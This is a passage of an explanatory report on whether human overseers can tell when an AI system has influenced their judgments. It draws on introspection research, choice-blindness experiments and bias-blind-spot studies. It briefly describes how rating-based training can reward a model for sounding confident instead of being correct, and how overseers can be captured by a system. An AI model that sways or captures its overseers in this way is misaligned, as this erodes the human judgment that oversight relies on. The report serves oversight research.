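# Can expert overseers reliably report whether the AI system they supervise has influenced them?

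## What counts as influence on an overseer, and what would a reliable report be?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people judge what AI systems produce or do, and acting on their judgment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. An overseer is anyone who does this work, whether for training, evaluation or approval. Overseers spend a long time with the systems they judge, and modern systems argue, explain and recommend. That contact may change how overseers judge, and their judgment is then no longer independent of the system. The usual way to find out whether this has happened is to ask the overseer. That question is harder than it sounds, and its meaning has to be clear before anyone can say how much to trust the answer.

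### Where people judge AI systems

Overseers judge models most often during training. Developers pay people to score or compare a model's outputs, then train the model to produce outputs that score well, often using a second model that predicts what the raters prefer. This rewards whatever gets a good rating. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol called open consultancy, in which a model picks one side of a yes-or-no question and writes a justification, and an evaluator says how likely that side is to be correct. In the protocol's original form, that likelihood becomes the model's reward. This trains the model to be right if the evaluator judges accurately, but an evaluator who is swayed by a confident tone trains it to sound confident.

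People also judge models before release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for evaluators and defines it financially and operationally, saying that they should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. These conditions are sensible protection against pressure from the company, but they don't address influence from the model. An evaluator who owns no Anthropic shares could still be influenced by spending a month reading Claude's accounts of its own behaviour.

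The third setting is everyday use, where an official, doctor or recruiter reviews a system's recommendations one at a time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard every legal regime relies on, and asks what must be true of the human for that safeguard to be real.

Each of these uses assumes that the judge's verdict adds something to the system's own. This assumption matters most in scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot fully check themselves. Researchers in this field commonly picture a powerful but untrusted model and a weaker but trusted judge. If the model can influence the judge, they no longer have a basis for trusting the judge.

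### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses a version of this worry. In the European Commission's consolidated text, it requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that enables overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and scoring credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

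The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems put on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

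Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the awareness the Act requires is a subjective internal state, and that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They argue that a provider cannot satisfy the article just by printing a warning, because the article requires effective oversight. But they also find the duty hard to enforce. A single decision will rarely show that bias occurred, and re-enacting the decision as an experiment would cost too much, so courts would probably have to rely on expert testimony. Technical standards might eventually specify what awareness requires. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

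In one case, Article 14 requires a stronger safeguard than awareness. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border work.

### Influence as a counterfactual

The question "did the system influence you?" compares two verdicts. For a given case, call the overseer's verdict after exposure to the system D(1), and the verdict the same overseer would have given without exposure D(0). Influence on that case is the difference:

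influence = D(1) − D(0)

The notation comes from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which uses it for decisions with and without an AI recommendation. Exposure needs a definition here, because an overseer has to read an answer to rate it. We count as exposure anything beyond the item being judged, which could be the model's own verdict, its argument, its apparent confidence, or months of earlier work with it. Each of these sets a different baseline, namely the verdict the overseer would have reached without it. The same overseer's verdict can show a lot of influence against one baseline and none against another.

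Suppose a reviewer scores a model-written patient leaflet for accuracy from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 60. The model has attached a note saying that it checked every dosage. The reviewer gives the leaflet 70 but would have given it 55 without the note, so the note's influence is 70 − 55 = 15 points, enough to turn a fail into a pass. A second reviewer would have given 70 with or without the note, so the influence on him is zero. A third also gives 70 but would have given 85 without the note, which she found defensive, so the influence on her is −15 points. The recorded score is 70 in all three cases. If asked whether the note affected their scores, all three reviewers may sincerely say no, but only the second would be correct.

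Only one of the two verdicts ever occurs. Once the reviewer has read the note, she can no longer observe D(0), the verdict she would have reached without it. "I would have said the same" is therefore an estimate, which may be accurate but is made after reading the note.

Agreement with the system doesn't show whether it influenced the overseer either. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) considers a yes-or-no decision under a positive recommendation, a negative one and none, which allows eight patterns of response. Some people decide the same way in all three cases, so they will often agree with the system without being influenced by it. Others decide one way without a recommendation and the opposite way with either one, so they are influenced even when they disagree with the recommendation.

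Randomising which cases come with a recommendation makes it possible to estimate the recommendation's average effect on decisions, though not its effect in any single case. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or can be released on a signature. A scoring formula based on age and criminal history produced a recommendation for every case, and the researchers showed it to the judge in a random subset. Their counts are given below.

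| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge imposed cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the formula recommended a signature | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Judge imposed cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge agreed with the formula | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Agreement rose by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed, because the recommendation seems to have moved some decisions toward bail and others away from it, though the movement away is small enough that chance could explain it. Anyone who looked only at the judge's overall severity would have concluded that the formula had no effect. On these figures, it changed the decision in at least five or six of every 100 cases, but there is no way to tell which ones, and the judge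 could not have told from the list of decisions either.

### Four things that can move

So far, influence has meant a change in one verdict. This kind is the easiest to define and often the least worrying, because its effect may end with that case.

An overseer's standard can also shift. A reviewer may assess every leaflet carefully while her pass mark slides from 60 to 50. Even experts at the frontier can agree about the level of danger and still differ on whether a threshold has been crossed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This is no sign that anyone swayed METR, but it shows where influence could enter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration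 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence the evaluators saw had multiple plausible interpretations, which leaves a good deal to their judgment. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a record of the procedure behind a piece of work shifted the threshold that judges applied to it. Those judges were language models, so the result is only suggestive for people.

A system can also change what an overseer attends to. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes a senior neuroscientist who asks AI for feedback on her grant proposals and does not worry about its effect on her thinking, because her "mind is active" and she feels free to ignore the comments. Requarth takes her reasoning seriously, since an expert can presumably tell when a suggestion gets the science wrong. But he separates that cognitive skill from the metacognitive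 skill of noticing that one's whole sense of the problem has shifted. When a system flags a weakness in a draft, the weakness becomes salient even if the author rejects the proposed fix, so she can reject every suggestion and still come away asking different questions. For an overseer, this would make a long list of overruled recommendations weaker evidence that the system had no influence than it seems. A reviewer who rejects all of the model's comments on dosages may never have examined the section on side effects. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, makes a similar point about professionals who keep the final decision while the system redistributes their attention, confidence and sense of responsibility.

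Requarth's essay argues from other people's experiments, and he says that nobody has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts undetected. He accepts that science may select for people who resist influence better than most, but he still puts the burden of proof on any group that claims to be the exception, which seems right.

The system may also influence the overseer's attitude to it, meaning how competent or well-intentioned they take it to be before looking at the case. Recchia and colleagues suggest that even highly trained judges may start out assuming that a model is extremely capable, since otherwise no one would pay them to evaluate it. That can easily lead them to assume that the model is also trustworthy. This attitude probably matters more than any one verdict, because it determines how closely the overseer examines everything else.

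A trial like the one in Dane County is good at detecting changes in single verdicts but much worse at detecting changes in a judge's standard or attitude. If either had drifted over months of seeing recommendations, the drift would affect both columns of the table, and the comparison would cancel it out. For a slow shift, the relevant D(0) is the verdict of an overseer who had not spent those months seeing recommendations. To report such a shift, a person would have to compare their present outlook with the one they remember having.

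### Influence is not always damage

Influence is not bad in itself. When a sound argument from the model changes an overseer's mind, that counts as influence under the definition above, and the overseer may judge better as a result. Some oversight methods depend on influence. In debate, two copies of a powerful model argue opposite sides before a human judge, and the method works only if the judge can be persuaded and true arguments tend to persuade better than false ones. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that overseers can also trust a model too little. Those who have learned to fear automation bias may discount correct outputs, which harms the people subject to the decision.

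The danger is capture, meaning lasting influence that moves an overseer's judgments toward the system's position whether or not that position is right. An overseer who shifts 15 points toward the model when it is right but only 2 points when it is wrong is using it well, while one who shifts 15 points in both cases is deferring, and is captured if the habit persists. The Dane County result falls somewhere between good use and capture. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation did not change the judge's misclassification rate, so it influenced the judge's decisions without improving them, but that alone does not establish lasting deference.

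Capture is harder to establish than influence, because you have to know which position is right. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring, in which the provider of a screening system calls it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's rule, but the gap is a single candidate and a human overseer could reasonably call the process fair. If the overseer reached that view after reading the system's explanation, whether it was capture or good sense depends on the correct standard of fairness. The provider, the employer and the courts may each apply a different standard.

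Showing that an AI system influenced an overseer takes different evidence from showing that it captured them. An overseer could truthfully report being influenced without having done anything wrong, and an auditor would learn very little about capture from that report.

### What "reliably" demands

An overseer's reports are reliable if they distinguish influenced judgments from uninfluenced ones. Measuring this requires both sensitivity, the share of influenced judgments that the overseer reports as influenced, and specificity, the share of uninfluenced judgments that the overseer reports as uninfluenced.

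Suppose that exposure moved 20 of 100 verdicts by ten points or more. (Some cut-off is necessary, or a shift of half a point would count.) The overseer reports influence on 6 of those 20 and, mistakenly, on 4 of the other 80. Sensitivity is 6/20, or 30%, and specificity is 76/80, or 95%. The overseer was right about 82 verdicts, and a colleague who always answers "no" would have been right about 80. Their overall accuracy is almost the same, but the colleague's sensitivity is zero and those answers carry no information. An overseer who always says "yes, probably" is equally uninformative, with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero. How far a denial can be trusted depends on both rates and on how common influence is. The overseer's own records are not enough to calculate the rates, because sorting the verdicts into the 20 and the 80 requires knowing what each verdict would have been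 without exposure.

A report can go wrong for three reasons. One is that the overseer has no access to the cause. The reviewer knows that she read the model's note, but she may not be able to observe its effect on her score. If she can't, her explanation is an inference about herself that an outsider could also make. Requarth admits that he, much like his colleague, checks for influence by asking whether it feels as though AI is influencing him, which works only if influence can be felt.

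Another is that she can't see what she would have decided without the note, and perfect insight into her own mind wouldn't change that. Suppose she correctly observes that the note reassured her about the dosages. Without it, she might have spent ten more minutes on the dosage table and found the same reassurance there, or she might have found an error. She therefore knows what caused her verdict but not whether she would have reached a different one without the note.

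The last is a motive to deny influence. Expert overseers are hired for their independent judgment, and admitting to influence casts doubt on their past verdicts as well as the present one. The law may strengthen this motive. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that if providers and deployers must effectively make overseers aware of automation bias, its occurrence could serve as evidence that they failed, and for providers a breach can bring a substantial fine. An overseer's admission of relying on the system could then become evidence against the company that supplied it or the overseer's own employer. Confidential reporting might help, as might a workplace that doesn't penalize the admission, but neither would help an honest overseer who cannot tell whether the system influenced them.

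## How well can people observe the causes of their own judgments?

An overseer may deny that an AI system influenced her, and how much to trust that denial depends partly on whether she can observe the causes of her judgment or has to infer them. Psychologists use the term "introspective access" for the ability to observe one's own mental processes directly, and they have argued for almost fifty years about how much of it people have. For most of that time, the dominant view was that people have little. The best recent experiments suggest that this view was too sceptical, but they test a different kind of self-knowledge from the one an overseer needs.

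### The 1977 experiments

The modern argument starts with *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviewed earlier research and added several small experiments. In the best known, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no. Some of those denials were probably true, since a few people would have picked the same pair anywhere on the table, but the strong preference for the right-hand pair means that others were false.

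In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the average rate of the expected answers (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never offered them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had some effect.

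Nisbett and Wilson checked these admissions by dividing the number of students who reported an influence by the number whom the pairs had probably influenced. For example, if 20 of 100 students who learned a pair say "Tide", compared with 10 of 100 who didn't, the pair accounts for about ten answers. Across eight target words the ratio ran from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody reported an influence that existed, and for others far more students reported one than the pair could have affected. Even a ratio of 100% would prove little, because the ten students who report an influence may not be the ten who were influenced. If the two groups didn't overlap at all, sensitivity would be zero.

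Two of the other studies come closer to an overseer's work. In one, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students denied that disliking the man had affected how they rated his accent. They said his accent had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made them rate it as irritating. The other study tested anchoring, in which a number or opinion seen earlier influences a later estimate. Sixty students estimated how people behaved on average in three experiments, some of them after learning what one randomly chosen person had done. This information affected some estimates enormously and others not at all, yet the students reported relying on it moderately every time.

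People also reported influences that weren't there. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one. An overseer could similarly blame an AI system for a verdict she would have reached anyway.

### Explanations from general theories

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own responses by asking themselves what would normally cause a response like theirs. For example, a fine knit is a more plausible reason to like a pair of stockings than the pair's position on a table. People get their theories about causes from their culture, explicit rules or experience, and applying one can feel just like introspection. The theories are often right, so the reports will often be right too, but they should be wrong when the real cause doesn't come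 to mind or seems too trivial to matter. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially unlikely to notice what they called the mechanics of judgment, such as the order in which items appear, contrasts between neighbouring items, and many anchoring effects.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this account. If people's reports come from theories that everyone shares, an outsider who only hears the situation described should give the same answers. They had women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job and varied five facts: whether the file said she was attractive, had superb grades, had spilled coffee during the interview, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed the effects from one-line descriptions.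 The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers agreed with the observers on every judgment, but the readers were right only about intelligence, where everyone knows what is supposed to count. The observers were just as accurate about intelligence, at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

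Some studies had found that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could describe with some accuracy how much weight they gave to different indicators. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that these professionals were reciting their training, and could have done so before seeing a single case. To test this, they proposed asking a stockbroker what weights the stockbroker next door uses, and checking whether his answer predicts his own behaviour as well as his description of his own weights does. The same doubt applies to overseers who work from a scoring guide, because an overseer can describe the guide accurately even if she has stopped following it.

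### Explaining a choice one did not make

The 1977 experiments compared groups, so they could rarely show that a particular person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to do this. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed the participant the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

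The researchers had 354 switched trials after excluding two people who saw through the trick because it was performed clumsily. Participants noticed 46 of the switches (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when counting every suspicion they voiced in interviews afterwards. They were no better at catching switches between less similar faces. Unlimited time helped somewhat, but participants who had it and judged dissimilar faces still caught no more than 27% of the switches on the spot. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

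Raters who didn't know which trials were switched found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between participants' explanations of real choices and their explanations of switched ones. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had, so they cannot have been remembering their original reasons. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so some trace of the real choice remained. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a switch, so they also overestimated their ability to detect one.

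The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly swapped jams and teas that people had just chosen, and people noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they noticed no more than half.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to ratings of AI answers. Fifty crowdworkers each picked the better answer in 20 pairs. On four of these trials, the next page labeled the rejected answer as their selection and asked them to justify it. Participants objected to only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended the other answer as specific and accurate, even though it described Lucifer as a planet.

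Some of that silence was probably due to politeness or haste. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, and paid crowdworkers have little reason to delay a task by objecting. Ordinary rating work doesn't involve secret swaps, so the 9% can't be used to estimate how many ratings are wrong. But the result does show that a rater's fluent justification is weak evidence about how they reached the rating.

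People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people who got the outcome they wanted through an incorrect action rejected it with very high confidence, and the rejection changed their later preferences. These findings don't show that people invent all their explanations. Johansson and colleagues were sure that most of their participants would have spotted the switches immediately if the task had been to look for them.

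### What the critics objected to

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had largely picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about which factors would matter were no more accurate than their participants' reports. They also accepted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that a factor can be necessary without being the main cause. Someone who says she chose Tide because her mother used it may be naming the more important reason, even if she would have named another detergent without the word pair.

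Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review selective and argued that many of the results could reflect demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that let people guess what answer the researcher expects. They also objected to the comparison with observers, and this objection seems strong, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. A reader who noticed that good grades raised her rating of the applicant's intelligence would agree with an observer who merely assumed it. If people beat observers, that is evidence of private knowledge, but a tie doesn't show whether people have any such knowledge.

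The Bellows study also has statistical weaknesses. Each correlation in the table rests on only five points, one for each fact in the file. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.14 from five points is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.9. Each point is also an average over many readers, so a reader who knew that the spilled coffee made her like the applicant more would count as mistaken if it put most others off. One reanalysis of the data found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes.

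Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, the leading defenders of verbal reports as scientific data, objected to when and how Nisbett and Wilson questioned people. They distinguished reporting a thought while having it from explaining afterwards why one did something. A person who thinks aloud during a task only has to say what is in working memory, which requires no theory about causes. Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked people afterwards why they had done something, which invites them to theorise. A reviewer who thinks aloud might say "it checked the dosages, so I'll skip the table". That would be good evidence that the AI influenced her, even if she didn't recognise the influence. But thinking aloud captures only thoughts that people have in words, so it would not have revealed the effect of position on people's choice of stockings.

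*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues, on philosophical grounds, that the shoppers in the same experiment were wrong about what caused their decision but not necessarily about the process of deciding. A shopper may have known that she was comparing the stockings, hesitating and then choosing. This may defend introspection as philosophers understand it, but it doesn't help an overseer report whether the system influenced her, because that is a question about causes.

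### People who knew their own weights

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these problems. Its five studies had 1,144 participants in total, recruited to match the US population by age, race and gender. In three of the studies, each person made 100 choices between two options, using a table that listed nine attributes of each. Two of these used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to describe it later.

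To check the descriptions, the researchers needed to know how people had in fact chosen. On the standard model, a person gives each attribute a weight w, multiplies it by the option's score x on that attribute, and adds up the results:

value of an option = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Suppose someone choosing between homes gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.675 + 0.04 = 0.715 to her. A home that scores 0.4 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen is worth 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, so she chooses the first. After 100 choices, the researchers could estimate the weights that best explained them. Only 40% of participants used this full weighted sum. The others took shortcuts, such as choosing by a single attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about, and the researchers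 fitted models of these too. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used the full sum, which probably made people's self-knowledge look worse than it was.

Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, since about half the people choosing homes had relied on one attribute and only had to name it. Excluding everyone who had relied on one attribute, the averages were still high, at 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People knew less about their method of choosing. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

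The remaining two studies compared these deciders with observers. Each observer saw all the choices that one decider had made and tried to work out the weights and the method. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy. This was a much harder comparison than the one-line descriptions of 1977, but the deciders still did better. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and by 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Deciders were also more likely to name the right method. Observers who resembled their decider in characteristics such as age and background did no better than others, so the deciders' advantage probably didn't come from theories that similar people share.

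These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation between reported and fitted weights. Their mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the furthest off, predicting 0.32. However, the scientists were right about how many people would describe the choice method correctly, predicting 36%.

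Nisbett and Wilson's theory can explain the high correlations, because the attributes were in plain view and were obvious reasons to want a home. The deciders' advantage is harder to explain. Nisbett and Wilson did allow that people know private facts, including what they were paying attention to, and could reply that a decider remembers looking at the "size" row each time. Morris and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out every such explanation. This explanation would matter little to someone who wants to use the reports, since a report based on remembered attention is still better than an outsider's guess. But it suggests that people may not know about influences they weren't attending to.

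Accuracy also varied widely between individuals, from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits that the researchers measured reliably predicted it, including people's own ratings of their self-insight. An overseer who says she knows what influences her judgments may therefore be right, but her saying so is not much evidence that she is.

### Unattended or inaccessible?

One possible reason for the spread is that some people were watching their own thinking and others weren't. Adam Morris, who led those studies, develops this idea in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025). He starts from the finding that people absorbed in a task can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene, though they see the gorilla easily once they look for it. He proposes that some mental processes go unreported for the same reason, and calls this internal inattentional blindness. On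 this view, a shopper might be able to notice the pull of the right-hand pair if she knew how to attend to it. Morris doesn't extend the claim to processes such as how the brain computes depth, which nobody is likely to become aware of however hard they try.

If Morris is right, training might help overseers report more accurately what influenced them. He cites three lines of experiments that suggest this. Hahn and colleagues found that people could accurately report their implicit attitudes, the automatic likes and dislikes that they often deny having, once prompted to attend to those reactions. Carpenter and colleagues gave people feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy in a visual task. Their confidence then tracked their accuracy more closely, both in that task and in a later memory task. Petitmengin and colleagues found less choice blindness in people who had been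 through guided interviews, in which a trained interviewer steers people away from theorising and back to what they experienced.

Morris calls this evidence suggestive at best. In each case, people may have become better at inferring things about themselves without observing anything new. The training also looks time-consuming, since a guided interview can take more than half an hour to cover a single moment of experience. An overseer also needs her attention for the work she is reviewing, and watching herself would take some of it away.

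He also describes what a proper test would require. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, but they usually deny that familiarity influenced them. A researcher could train people's attention and see whether they begin to report the effect. Few people would guess that the effect disappears when all the showings of an item come in a row, so if trained people reported an influence of familiarity when it was present and none when it was absent, they would probably be observing it. This matters for AI oversight because a reviewer who reads thousands of answers from one model could easily grow fond of its style.

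### From visible attributes to outside influence

Knowing how much weight you gave to something is different from knowing whether someone else changed that weight. The leaflet reviewer described earlier, whose pass mark is 60, normally gives dosage accuracy a weight of 0.5, readability 0.3 and side effects 0.2. After some weeks of reading a model's comments, which focus on readability, she gives readability 0.5 and dosage accuracy 0.3. A new leaflet earns 30 for dosages, 90 for readability and 70 for side effects, so it passes with 68, whereas under her old weights it would have failed with 56.

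- With her old weights: 15 + 27 + 14 = 56, a fail.
- With her new weights: 9 + 45 + 14 = 68, a pass.

If asked how she judges leaflets, she could report her new weights exactly, which would give her a perfect correlation of 1.0 on the measure that Morris and colleagues used. She could also say sincerely that the model had not influenced her, and she would be wrong by 12 points. As with any slow shift, she could notice this one only by remembering how she used to judge.

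An older experiment, described by Nisbett and Wilson, suggests how badly that memory can fail. Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including the busing of children to integrate schools. A week or two later, they put students who agreed about busing into groups of three, along with a well-prepared fellow student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing came out against it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers, and warned them that they would check. Students who hadn't been in a discussion remembered well. Those who had been persuaded remembered having held more or less their new opinion all along, and none of them said that the discussion had changed their position. An overseer whose outlook has drifted over months of work with a system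 is in a similar position, but has to remember further back.

Other studies in this research are closer parallels to other kinds of influence. The matches below are analogies, since only Wu's crowdworkers were judging an AI system.

| Influence on an overseer | Nearest experiment | What people in it could report |
|---|---|---|
| The importance she now gives to a listed criterion | Choices between homes and films | Their current weights, often accurately |
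| A score from the model, seen before she gives her own | Estimates after learning about one person | Moderate reliance, whatever the truth |
| A pleasant or confident tone that colours her view of the substance | The warm and cold teacher | Denial, and sometimes cause and effect reversed |
| The order in which answers appear | The identical stockings | Almost universal denial |
| A wrong summary of what she herself decided earlier | Swapped faces and swapped AI answers | Usually nothing, followed by reasons for the wrong choice |
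| A gradual change of outlook | The busing discussions | An old opinion remembered as the new one |

Self-report should work best when the model makes an explicit argument about something on the reviewer's list and she consciously accepts it. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about a cause when it is easy to recall and plausible and there are few other plausible causes, as is the case here. This kind of influence is also the easiest for someone else to examine, because they can read the argument. Self-report should work worst for omissions. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people rarely notice how far their judgments depend on things that didn't happen. If a model's summary leaves out a side effect, the reviewer can't cite the omission as a reason for her verdict unless she learns of it some other way.

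Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that would come close to settling how far their result applies to outside influences on judgment. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes in ways that are hard to predict. Researchers could show such cues to some participants and then ask them how their way of choosing had changed. Accurate answers would be strong evidence that people can detect such influences. Morris and colleagues did not run this experiment, so their high correlations measure how well people know their current standards but provide very little evidence about whether people would notice a system changing those standards.

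## Why do people find bias in others and not in themselves?

An overseer who misses an influence on her own judgment may still notice the same influence on a colleague. People tend to rate themselves as less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. They have found it in students, air travellers, online workers and forensic examiners. An overseer who says an AI system sways her colleagues but not her is therefore giving the answer most people would give, whether or not it is true. But the blind spot concerns how people compare themselves with others, so it is not enough to show that any one denial is false.

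### Measuring the blind spot

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions avoided the word "bias" and spoke of an "effect" or "tendency". The students rated how strongly they showed each one, and how strongly the average American did. The score is the difference between the two ratings, averaged over all the biases:

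blind spot = rating of others − rating of self

These students might have been right, since people at a selective university may reason better than most. The researchers therefore asked the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. If everyone had rated accurately, the average self-rating would have equaled the average rating of classmates, but the students still rated themselves less biased.

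Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, turned the method into a standard scale with 14 biases. Of 661 Americans who took it, 85% scored above zero by a fairly lenient statistical test, and only one person scored clearly below. Scores were stable, correlating at 0.80 across two sittings eight days apart. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, later gave the same descriptions to Americans and Canadians, then ran a second experiment with six biases.

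| Participants | Compared with | Scale | Others | Self | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Stanford students | Average American | 1–9 | 6.75 | 5.31 | 1.44 |
| 30 Stanford students | Average classmate | 1–9 | 5.85 | 5.05 | 0.80 |
| 172 US online workers (Scopelliti and colleagues) | Average American | 1–7 | 5.40 | 3.97 | 1.43 |
| 653 Americans and Canadians (Mandel and colleagues) | Average survey respondent | 1–7 | 4.73 | 4.20 | 0.53 |
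| 404 Americans and Canadians (Mandel and colleagues) | Average survey respondent | 1–7 | 4.84 | 4.36 | 0.48 |

The gap between the bias people see in themselves and in others is largest when they compare themselves with the average American. It nearly disappeared when the first group of Stanford students rated one of their parents. An overseer's score would probably depend a good deal on whether the question mentioned "most people" or a colleague she knows well.

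Pronin and colleagues also asked people about judgments they had just made. They had 91 students rate themselves against the average Stanford student on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that 70–80% of people rate themselves as better than average on good qualities, and said how the most objective measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) thought they had rated themselves too highly. Another 63% stood by their ratings, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

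A 2021 replication of this work ran three preregistered experiments, in which 969 people from Hong Kong and the United States completed the bias ratings. On average, they rated themselves as less biased than others, with a combined effect of d = −1.00. Here d is the average gap between the two ratings divided by the gap's standard deviation across people. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 84% of people rate themselves as less biased than others. In the largest experiment, only 109 of 621 people admitted to having flattered themselves, although the 621 included some who had not rated themselves above average and so had less to admit.

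The replication differed from the original study in one result. Pronin and colleagues had also asked about three failings that people usually notice in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and underestimating how long their work will take. The Stanford students rated themselves no better than their classmates on these. People in the replication did rate themselves better, though the effect was much smaller than for biases (d = −0.34). The original class was probably too small to show a difference of this size.

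### Judging oneself by thoughts and others by behaviour

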